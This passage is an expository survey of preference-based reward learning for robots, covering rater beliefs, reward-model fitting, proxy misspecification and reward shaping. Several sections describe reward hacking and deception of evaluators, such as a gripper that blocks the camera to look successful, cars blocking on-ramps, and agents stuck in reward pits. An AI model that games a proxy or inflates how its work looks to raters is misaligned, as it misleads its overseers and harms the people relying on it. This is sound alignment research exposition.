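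These participants knew the rules and could see the whole map. Someone watching a short clip of a robot has to guess what will happen next, often from its posture. If the rater prefers the steadier robot because it is less likely to fall later, a method based on partial return will treat steadiness as valuable in itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this kind of misreading. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they use.

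### What raters believe about the robot and its surroundings

Under the regret model, raters judge a clip as if the robot will behave perfectly after it ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters' labels instead depend on how capable they believe the robot is. In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained car will make mistakes, a rater who prefers that road is training it to drive where a mistake could be disastrous.

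Dandekar and colleagues also describe a simpler case in which the agent chooses between a safe action worth nothing and a risky one that can lead to a win or a loss. The risky action is worth taking only if the agent will go on to win more than half the time. Two raters who want exactly the same outcome can therefore give opposite labels because one thinks the agent is more skilful. In a study with human participants, the researchers shifted people's preferences significantly by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities. This suggests that appearances could also affect labels by changing those beliefs, since a robot that moves smoothly may look more competent than it is.

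Raters can also be wrong about the robot's surroundings. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, IJCAI 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 211 participants. Participants helped plan a route across a grid for an elf, Elfie, who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers showed them pictures of both dry grass and ice, then randomly assigned each participant to one of these two settings. They also chose at random whether to tell each participant that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and nobody saw Elfie carry out a plan.

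Participants next rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path beside the holes. They then gave feedback by choosing between two paths, dragging parts of a path to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to make a new plan. The researchers measured whether this feedback was closer to the best paths for slippery ground or for stable ground.

Telling raters the ground was stable lowered their perceived risk of slipping by 1.33 standard deviations in the grass group and by 0.92 in the ice group. The researchers estimate that this change in belief moved feedback towards the stable-ground paths by 0.59 standard deviations in the grass group (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.92) and by 0.33 in the ice group (0.15 to 0.55). They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not remove the problem.

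The instructions had a further effect of 0.48 standard deviations in the grass group and 0.66 in the ice group that the slip ratings did not explain. Some participants may have taken the instructions as a hint about which path to choose, although Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without recommending a route. They randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the total effect is more certain than the share that came from changes in beliefs.

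A reward model that ignores such beliefs can wrongly treat them as preferences. If people choose long detours because they wrongly think the ground is slippery, the model may learn that they like long detours. A grid with two very different descriptions is much simpler than a real robot's surroundings, and almost all the participants came from one university. Raters of robot videos also see the robot move, which may correct some false beliefs. But as Shaheen and colleagues point out, a cautious person may keep the agent from ever trying a safe action, so the false belief that it is dangerous goes uncorrected.

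## How a cue passes from labels to the reward model and then to behaviour

A label given for the wrong reason does damage only when it is used in training. Fitting a reward model to the labels builds the raters' habits into the reward function, and the robot is then trained to score highly on that function. The robot can therefore behave badly even if the reward model fits the labels as well as possible.

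### What fitting recovers

Suppose a rater scores every clip by some personal rule $h$ and chooses between two clips with the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for the difference $h_1 - h_2$. The reward model has no access to the rule, only to the answers. If raters compare the same pair many times and pick clip 1 in a share $q$ of cases, the average loss on that pair is

$$-\left[\, q \log P + (1-q)\log(1-P) \,\right]$$

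where $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability. This loss is smallest when $P = q$. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in reward, so the best fit sets

$$R_1 - R_2 = \log\frac{q}{1-q} = h_1 - h_2$$

Repeating this for every pair gives all the differences in score between clips, which determine the rater's rule $h$ up to an added constant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* cites this argument, from Skalse and colleagues, to explain why comparisons are informative when raters see everything and judge by the true reward. But the argument doesn't require $h$ to be the true reward, so if raters score clips by speed, the reward model learns to reward speed.

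Collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of the same rule. If the rater picks the faster clip 92% of the time, the standard error of that estimated share is about 3 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 0.3 with 10,000. Christiano and colleagues defined success to mean that if a reward function generated the preferences, the agent should score highly on that function. By this standard, an agent that runs as fast as it can has succeeded if its raters care only about speed.

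The reward model often has inputs that the rater lacks, but they don't help much. In the simulated robot tasks, it received the robot's actions, which include the joint torques. But if the labels depend only on speed, the best fit gives torque no weight of its own.

Labels can also override designers' prior knowledge. *Residual Reward Models* starts from a hand-written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction to it. In one test, the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. An agent trained on the reversed reward alone could not learn the task, but with the learned correction it reached a 100% success rate. This override was desirable because a program generated the labels from the true reward. Labels that favoured speed could presumably override a designer's penalty on torque in the same way, within the limits on the size of the correction.

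### A runner with hidden joint strain

The numbers in this example are invented. Take the walking robot from earlier, turn it into a runner and double the cost of wear. The runner moves at speed $v$, and strain on its joints, which no video shows, costs $0.2v^2$. The intended reward is

$$G(v) = v - 0.2\,v^2$$

Each clip shows the robot at one speed, $v$, and the formula gives the total for the clip. The total is greatest at $v = 2.5$, where it equals 1.25. The rater sees only speed, so the rater's rule is $h(v) = v$.

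Early in training, the robot is slow and every clip shows a speed between 0 and 2.5. The intended reward rises with speed throughout this range, so the faster clip in every pair is the better one. A reward model that has learned to score clips by speed therefore ranks all held-out pairs as the designers would.

Given two clips at speeds 2.5 and 1.5, the rater picks the faster one with probability 0.73. Someone judging by the intended reward would pick it with probability 0.55, because the extra speed barely outweighs the extra strain. Accuracy does not measure this difference. A finer test on held-out labels would not reveal it either, because those labels come from the same rater. To detect it, the designers would need labels from someone who knows about the strain.

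Training now pushes the robot towards higher learned reward:

| Speed $v$ | Learned reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | −1.2 |

Up to 2.5, the learned reward trains the robot to do what the designers want. At 4, the robot's behaviour is worth no more to them than it was at 1. At 5, it is worth no more than standing still, and at 6 it is worth less. The learned reward rises throughout, so anyone watching the training curve sees what looks like steady progress.

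Collecting fresh labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, makes no difference in this example, because a rater who sees only speed prefers the clip at 5 to the one at 2.5 with probability 0.92. A rater judging by the intended reward would prefer the clip at 2.5 with probability 0.78. If the video had included a strain gauge and the rater had used it, the same schedule of new comparisons would have begun to correct the reward soon after the robot passed its best speed.

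The harm also depends on what the robot can do. A runner with a top speed of 2.5 loses nothing from the mistaken reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related general result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy with little information can improve on present performance. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

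### When the visible quantity uses up the hidden one

The running robot has to trade speed against the condition of its joints. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such a trade-off makes an incomplete reward harmful.

One theoretical model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each one. Every attribute uses some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The agent receives a proxy that increases with some attributes and omits the rest, and it keeps changing the world to increase that proxy for as long as it can.

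If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further, spend the freed resources on one in the proxy, and raise its score. The result may still be acceptable if the floor is high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions for a disaster. Complete optimisation brings overall value down to any given level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds for every such proxy exactly when the possible states above any given value form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

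The runner fits this model if its second attribute is joint condition $j$, which can be no better than $-0.2v^2$. The designers value $v + j$, but the proxy contains only $v$, so the robot speeds up until joint condition reaches its floor. With a floor of −1.25, it stops at a speed of 2.5, which gives the highest possible value. With a floor of −5, it reaches a speed of 5 and a value of 0, and with a floor of −20, it reaches a speed of 10 and a value of −10.

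Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the value gained per unit of resource spent on it. For the runner's speed this is $1/(0.4v)$, and for joint condition it is always 1. At a speed of 1, a unit of resource spent on speed adds 2.5 units of value, so moving resources from the joints to speed raises total value. The two sensitivities are equal at a speed of 2.5. At a speed of 5, moving a unit from the joints to speed adds only half as much value as it removes. An incomplete reward can therefore help for a long time before it does harm.

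Some of these conditions fit robots better than others. Speed, energy use and wear compete for what the motors can deliver. But an untrained robot is far from its physical limits, and it can't move fast if it keeps falling over. Learning to stay upright improves both speed and posture, so a reward for speed can also improve posture until the robot is good enough for the two to conflict.

The floor varies even more. Ignoring the small torque penalty does little harm for a fast Cheetah, but the floor is much lower on a physical robot, where the omitted attribute might be the condition of a gearbox or the safety of someone nearby. The theorem also concerns the limit of optimization, whereas real training runs stop, and they often get stuck well before the proxy reaches its maximum.

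Another condition is that the proxy ignores the omitted attributes completely. This may not hold when raters mark down jerky movement, because doing so could give strain some indirect weight. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report a similar objection by Neth, who argued that a proxy can respond to every attribute and still go wrong by being too simple. They prove that catastrophic proxies of this kind can also exist.

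They also study a finite world in which the agent's values agree with people's in all but a small share of states. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong state is enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Their example is a railway junction with two switches. The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash, so with enough optimising power it will choose the crash. They show what could get past a check on the agent's values, but they don't estimate how likely training is to produce such an agent. Raters who judge by speed make a much less arbitrary mistake, but they make it in the states that training leads the robot towards.

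Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every attribute the proxy omits unchanged, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. A runner at its physical limit could then go faster only by finding a gait that put no more strain on its joints. The second is for a person to keep revising the proxy so that it includes whatever currently matters most. This works if the agent changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. The person in their model also sees the full state of the world before each revision, whereas raters in the training loop revise the reward from the same kind of video each time.

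### A correlation that fails under optimisation

The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, given earlier, requires only a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, not a list of attributes. One of the paper's test cases also involves speed, but the researchers wrote the proxy by hand and used no raters. A few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers, and the true reward is short commutes. Average speed is a good proxy under ordinary driving because traffic moves faster when commutes are short. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely but the drivers on the ramps never got to work.

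A learned reward also counts as a correlated proxy if it predicts the true reward well on the behaviour that raters compared. A reward fitted to speed-based labels correlates with the intended goal only as well as speed does.

The paper proves that a policy can't lose too much if it stays close enough to the base policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Write $g_{\text{true}}$ for a policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $g_{\text{proxy}}$ for its gain on the proxy, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

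$$g_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{g_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward, which nobody can observe. The right side rises with the policy's gain on the proxy and falls with its distance from the base policy. This distance, $\chi^2$ (chi-squared divergence), compares how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action. It is large when the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes.

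Suppose the runner's base policy spends a third of its time at each of the speeds 1, 2 and 3. The correlation between speed and intended reward is then 0.87. A policy that always runs at 3 has a $\chi^2$ of 2. It gains 1.22 standard deviations on the proxy and the penalty is 0.71, so the theorem guarantees that intended reward rises by at least 0.11. It actually rises by 0.13, from 1.07 to 1.20.

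If the base policy also runs at 5 in one step in a thousand, a policy that always runs at 5 gains 3.6 standard deviations on the proxy but has a $\chi^2$ of 999, which makes the penalty about 18. Training that subtracts this penalty will keep the policy away from that speed. If the base policy never runs at 5, the theorem doesn't apply to a policy that does.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a sharper bound, which guarantees the full 0.13 in the example at speed 3. Its method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation. The correlation does not limit the true reward in situations the base policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad, which in principle should keep the policy out of them. The researchers found that policies trained with the original method still sometimes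 entered such situations, because the network that estimated the distance had received too little training.

The original experiments compared this penalty with the one common in language-model training, which limits how much the policy's choice of action changes in each situation. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty weight in each case, and higher is better:

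| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Blood glucose control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on changed actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on changed situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, the proxy was the cost of insulin. Giving a patient slightly less insulin each time changes each action only a little, but the effect adds up to dangerous glucose levels. A runner could go wrong in the same way, since a little more torque in each stride may add up to a much higher speed. For robots, it therefore seems more important to limit the situations a policy reaches than to limit its individual actions.

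But to set the penalty, designers need to know the correlation with a reward they can't observe. The 2026 paper notes that the original researchers chose the best setting by looking at the true reward, and that there is no principled way to choose it yet. A suitable setting may not even exist. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in simple grid worlds: a safe one, one that exploited the proxy and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty weight ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both of the others, because a weight large enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement. The same problem could arise for a robot that begins by flailing on the floor, because a policy that stays close to that behaviour will never learn to run.

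*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy reward instead of restraining the policy. It proves that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy under the true reward. This guarantee presumably wouldn't hold for the runner if the feedback came from raters who can't see strain.

### Raters who guess at what they cannot see

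The runner's rater ignores strain, but a more careful rater would try to estimate it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses raters who know what they want but see only part of what happened, so they have to form beliefs about the rest.

After watching a clip, such a rater assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced what they saw, then averages the true reward over these possibilities, weighted by probability. This average, $G_{\text{obs}}$, is how good the clip looks to the rater, and $G$ is how good it actually is. The rater chooses between clips by $G_{\text{obs}}$, so by the fitting argument the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ rather than $G$, even with unlimited comparisons. The paper calls these assumptions optimistic because people are less consistent than such a rater.

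The rater can be wrong about a clip in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much the rater overestimates the clip, and $E^-$ is how much the rater underestimates it. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises the average overestimate and looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if it lowers the average underestimate but is actually worse. The paper's examples involve a software agent that hides error messages or fills its log with needless detail.

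In an invented example, a robot gripper gets 10 points for grasping an object and succeeds in 60% of its attempts. Failures are obvious on video, but a successful grasp looks the same as the gripper placed between the object and the camera. Whenever raters see either one, they are 90% sure that the robot has grasped the object.

The other robot gets 10 points for tightening a bolt. Raters can't see whether the bolt is tight, and if the robot moves on, they think there is an even chance that it is. The robot can prove the bolt is tight by tugging on it in front of the camera, but this wastes time worth 2 points.

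| Behaviour | True value | How good it looks | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp the object | 6 | 5.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Place the hand in front of it | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tighten the bolt and move on | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Tighten the bolt and tug on it | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Placing the hand in front of the object is deceptive inflation, and tugging on the bolt is overjustification. Training on the labels favours both. More suspicious raters would not solve the gripper's problem, because the real grasp and the fake one look identical, so doubt lowers both scores in the same proportion. Raters who trusted the robot more would help with the bolt, because if they were more than 80% sure that an untested bolt was tight, they would rate moving on above tugging.

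The paper proves that, if each state always produces the same observation, at least one of these failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. By definition, how good a policy looks equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse must therefore have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate or both.

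By this definition, the runner at speed 5 also shows deceptive inflation. A rater who assumes there is no strain overestimates this runner by 5 points, compared with 1.25 for the runner at speed 2.5. The term applies even though the fast runner hides nothing, because it describes only what happens to the rater's estimate. A rater who knew that strain equals $0.2v^2$ could calculate it from the speed and avoid the error.

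If designers know what raters believe, they can fit the reward model to $G_{\text{obs}}$ and work backwards to $G$. The paper shows that this recovers the true values in some cases but not in others. When two outcomes always look the same, such as a gentle grip and a crushing one, the labels reveal only their average value, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Any reward with the right average fits the labels equally well, including one that strongly favours crushing. In four small simulations with an artificial rater, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the labels had left the reward ambiguous.

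Later work has tried to make this more practical. Because nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about everything that might have happened in a robot's surroundings, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents what a rater believes about a behaviour as a list of features and their strengths. It also doesn't require an exact model of the rater, only one flexible enough to represent every combination of values and feedback that the rater's true beliefs allow. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) applies the analysis to evaluators who lack the time to examine everything an agent did, and tries to reduce the gap from the evaluators' side.

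*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes both problems from misprediction, in which people misjudge what will follow from an interaction with an AI system. For example, a rater might see everything in a clip of a robot and still fail to foresee that the robot will fall after the clip ends.

### When the model of the rater is slightly wrong

Correcting for raters' habits requires a model of the rater. That model will never be exact, so it matters whether a small error in it leads to only a small error in the reward.

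*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how errors in the assumed model of a person affect rewards inferred from demonstrations, where the person performs the task, rather than from comparisons. It proves that, for tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the inferred reward badly wrong. This holds for any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, even if the person would most probably have acted exactly as demonstrated. The proof constructs such a person by changing the model's probabilities only at the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real person's differences from the model would coincide with the data in this way.

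Their positive result excludes these cases by assuming that people's behaviour responds smoothly to the reward (technically, that it is strongly log-concave). Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla more popular again. Under this assumption,

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

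where $D$ is the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and $c$ is a constant that is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. The assumption can fail, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where it does.

The experiments supported the positive result. Some simulated people in grid worlds who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about immediate rewards. Others used demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred location of the pad became more accurate as the assumed model of the players came closer to their real behaviour.

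Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic about the same kind of inference. They characterise exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a given size, and find that very mild departures can cause very large errors. The two results differ mostly in which departures they allow. Hong and colleagues get their reassuring bound by ruling out certain kinds of human behaviour, and nobody has shown that raters of robot clips meet that condition.

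*When Your AIs Deceive You* shows that, for comparisons, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as exact knowledge of the beliefs would have determined those values completely. The case of the gentle and crushing grips does not meet that condition. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that must itself estimate the state of the world. Mistakes in those estimates add a term to the error in the reward, alongside the usual error from having too few labels.

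Designers' error in modelling the runner's rater can be small for some pairs of clips and large for others. Suppose they assume that the rater judges by the intended reward. For clips at speeds 2.5 and 1.5, the divergence between the rater's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones is 0.07, which would be hard to detect without many repeated comparisons. For clips at 5 and 2.5, it is 1.14, about 16 times as large. Designers who checked their model of the rater on early clips would find it nearly right, but it would be least accurate on the fast clips that training produces later.

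## When rewarding visible progress helps and when it misleads

The raters in the runner example did harm by favouring speed, but favouring visible progress can help when a task's official reward is very hard to learn from. If a game gives points only for reaching a distant key, an agent that starts with random moves may never reach it and so never receive a reward. A rater can help by preferring clips in which the agent at least moves towards the key. Researchers call such extra guidance reward shaping.

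### Ant, Enduro and Q*bert

The four-legged Ant robot that Christiano and colleagues trained did significantly better with 700 human labels than with labels from a program that looked up the true reward. They credit the instruction to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The true reward also included a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The raters' instructions may have worked better because they also said how to compare two robots that weren't upright. They favored the one with the higher body, so a robot could win comparisons before it had learned to stand.

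In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so the algorithm used in 2017 had trouble learning from the game score. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing cars, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

That advantage depended on the algorithm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared the 2017 algorithm with another algorithm, DQN, using labels that a program generated from the game score. In Enduro, the 2017 algorithm scored 0 and DQN scored about 1,600. The raters had made up for the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration, which a different algorithm could also fix.

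Some of the benefit of shaping doesn't require human judgment. With 1,400 labels from the program, the simulated robots did slightly better than robots trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

Human labels helped less in Q*bert, where the agent never finished the first level, possibly because raters had trouble recognising progress in short clips of the game and so could not reliably reward it.

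### Nine games, two kinds of rater

Ibarz and colleagues made a broader comparison in nine Atari games. Their agents first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips. Most experiments used a synthetic rater, a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. In others, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The researchers measured success by the game score after 50 million steps.

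| Game | Human labels compared with synthetic ones | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | Better | Raters probably shaped the reward in a useful way |
| Breakout | Clearly worse | Raters valued hitting the ball above scoring points |
| Pong | Clearly worse | Raters valued hitting the ball above scoring points |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Clearly worse | Raters marked down deaths, and the agent became passive |
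| Enduro | Similar | Both learned rewards matched the score well |
| Q*bert | Similar | Human labels missed small differences, such as one tile covered or two, but this mattered little over longer stretches |
| Hero | Similar | The pattern resembled Q*bert |
| Private Eye | Similar | Points were rare, so few comparisons were informative |
| Seaquest | Similar | The agent never learned to bring its submarine to the surface |

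Hitting the ball in Pong or Breakout is a good visible cue for a beginner, because a player who keeps missing can't score. But the raters' preference for hits sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, since the restart gave it an easy hit. In Pong, the agent improved significantly with more human labels, so this preference may not explain the whole performance gap.

Montezuma's Revenge is an exploration game in which points are rare. The game score does not penalise deaths, but the raters did, apparently to teach the agent to play carefully. However, an agent that stays alive by avoiding every danger makes little progress.

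Random labelling mistakes also contributed to the failure. Ibarz and colleagues found that between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong. When they added errors at these rates to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Their results don't show how much of the failure came from mistakes and how much from penalising deaths.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Each result with human raters comes from one run, compared with three for the synthetic rater. Human labels also arrived only about every six hours, or 1.2 million agent steps, while synthetic labels arrived every 100,000 steps, so agents with human raters trained longer on an outdated reward. The game score is also only one version of the goal. A designer might well want an agent that avoids dying, though probably not one that hardly moves.

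In Seaquest, an agent can learn to pursue small visible successes and neglect a larger one even when no rater has made a mistake. The player earns points by shooting enemies and by carrying divers to the surface. A comparison records only which clip was better, so a clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with one worth 10. The labels therefore did not convey how much more the divers were worth. The agent also gained more from extra shooting time than it lost from the small penalty at the end of a game. It scored about 500, against 12,400 for an agent trained on the game score, although that agent received the score at every step and the labels covered less than 1% of the experience.

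### Reward pits

In games that are hard to explore, raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. But the agent got stuck in repetitive and useless behaviour instead of exploring further. Ibarz and colleagues call these traps "reward pits". They occurred even though raters might be expected to do best in such games, since people can see a promising route long before the agent has earned any points.

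Suppose raters prefer clips in which a character walks towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards it and nothing for other steps. An agent that walks 10 steps to the ladder and climbs it earns 10 points. One that keeps walking back and forth earns 10 points on every approach. A rater watching a 1.7-second clip sees the character heading for the ladder and can't tell that this is its fiftieth approach. Even a rater who could tell would be right to ignore it, because raters are instructed to judge only what happens in the clip.

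Ibarz and colleagues cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) as evidence that people are bad at shaping rewards. The paper gives a more specific account of the problem. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and rated every move from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, some participants saw a dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, others saw one that took a safe detour, and the rest saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the safe detour.

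The first step of that round got an average rating of 9.8 from people whose dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route. These people were judging whether the dog had improved on its earlier behavior. A fixed reward function can't represent that, because it gives the same step the same reward regardless of what the dog did before.

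MacGlashan and colleagues think it is useful for trainers to praise a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and to stop later. But earlier studies had found that when an algorithm treats this praise as a reward to collect, the result is often "positive reward cycles". Their algorithm instead treats each rating as an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's current behaviour, and they used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. Their participants rated single moves, so the effect may be weaker when raters compare two clips from the same stage of training.

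Demonstrations guided exploration more reliably in the Atari experiments. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from synthetic labels alone but began to improve when they also had demonstrations. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played worse than the trained agents.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which rewards can be added without changing which policy is best. Klassen's (2016) lecture of the same title shows how an added reward can change the best policy, using the example of a bicycle on a short track. Every move loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains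 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without a time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by going to the goal.

Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The solution is to charge the agent for losing progress as much as it earned for making it. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which says how promising the situation is. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the bonus is

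$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each position along the track and $\gamma = 1$, the bonus adds 3 points for moving forward and subtracts 3 for moving back. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

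The same cancellation happens over any run. Each potential that the agent gains on arriving in a situation, it gives up on leaving. If the run goes on indefinitely and $\gamma$ is below 1, only the starting potential remains:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left[\, r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \,\right] = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t \; - \; \Phi(s_0)$$

The bonus shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds even for a badly chosen potential, although it may slow learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

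A flat bonus for posture is one of those other kinds. Suppose a warehouse robot gets 2 points for picking up a parcel. It starts and finishes the run upright but must crouch for 3 of the 10 steps to reach the parcel. One designer adds 1 point for every upright step. Another gives standing a potential of 1 and crouching a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 1$, so the robot loses a point when it crouches and regains it when it stands up.

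| Behaviour | Task reward | Total with flat bonus | Total with potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 |
| Pick up the parcel | 2 | 2 + 7 = 9 | 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 |

With the flat bonus, the robot does best by standing still instead of picking up the parcel. A bonus of half a point per upright step would have been harmless, because the robot would then earn 5.5 points for picking up the parcel and 5 for standing still. So the size of a flat bonus matters, but raters who compare clips don't choose it directly.

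Raters could teach either kind of bonus. With $\gamma = 1$, a potential-based bonus over a clip adds up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Raters would teach this if they judged how much the situation improved during the clip and marked down a step back as strongly as they rewarded a step forward. Raters who choose the more upright robot teach something closer to the flat bonus. This probably did no harm with Ant because staying upright rarely conflicts with running for a four-legged robot.

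Judging decisions instead of outcomes can also produce a safe bonus. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* asks why it works so well in practice to assume that people judge by partial return, when this describes them poorly. If they really judge by regret, the reward model learns the optimal advantage, which for a task without chance events is

$$A^*(s, a) = r + \gamma\,V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

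This is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, with $V^*$ (the most reward still available) as the potential. An agent trained on it therefore has the same best policy and learns at each step whether its action was the best one available. However, this works only if raters know which actions are best and the reward model fits their judgments accurately. A rater who overestimates the value of walking towards a ladder could still create a reward pit.

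### Posture bonuses for a running humanoid

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of bonus on a simulated humanoid learning to run. They wrote all the rewards by hand and used no raters. The basic reward covered speed, turning, torque and smooth movement. Robots trained on it alone tended to run with their legs turned inward, which made fast turns difficult. The researchers then added bonuses for an upright body, a body height of 60 centimetres and well-aligned joints, either as flat bonuses or in potential-based form. Both versions corrected the gait.

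The difference appeared when the researchers scaled each bonus from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. Large flat bonuses lowered the robot's basic reward, and the bonus for staying upright was especially harmful because a running body naturally leans and sways. The size of the potential-based bonuses mattered much less. These bonuses also influenced the final posture less. With the flat height bonus, the robot ran at an average height of 59.6 centimetres, close to the target, while with the potential-based one it averaged 63.9.

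Jeon and colleagues found only a marginal gain in learning speed, so for them the main benefit was easier tuning. They also gave up the strict guarantee by setting $\gamma$ to 1 in the bonus but not in the rest of the training, because this made learning more stable. Still, their result suggests that the rule for Ant might not carry over to a humanoid. Raters who always prefer an upright body, whatever the difference in speed, judge in a way that resembles a very large flat bonus for posture.

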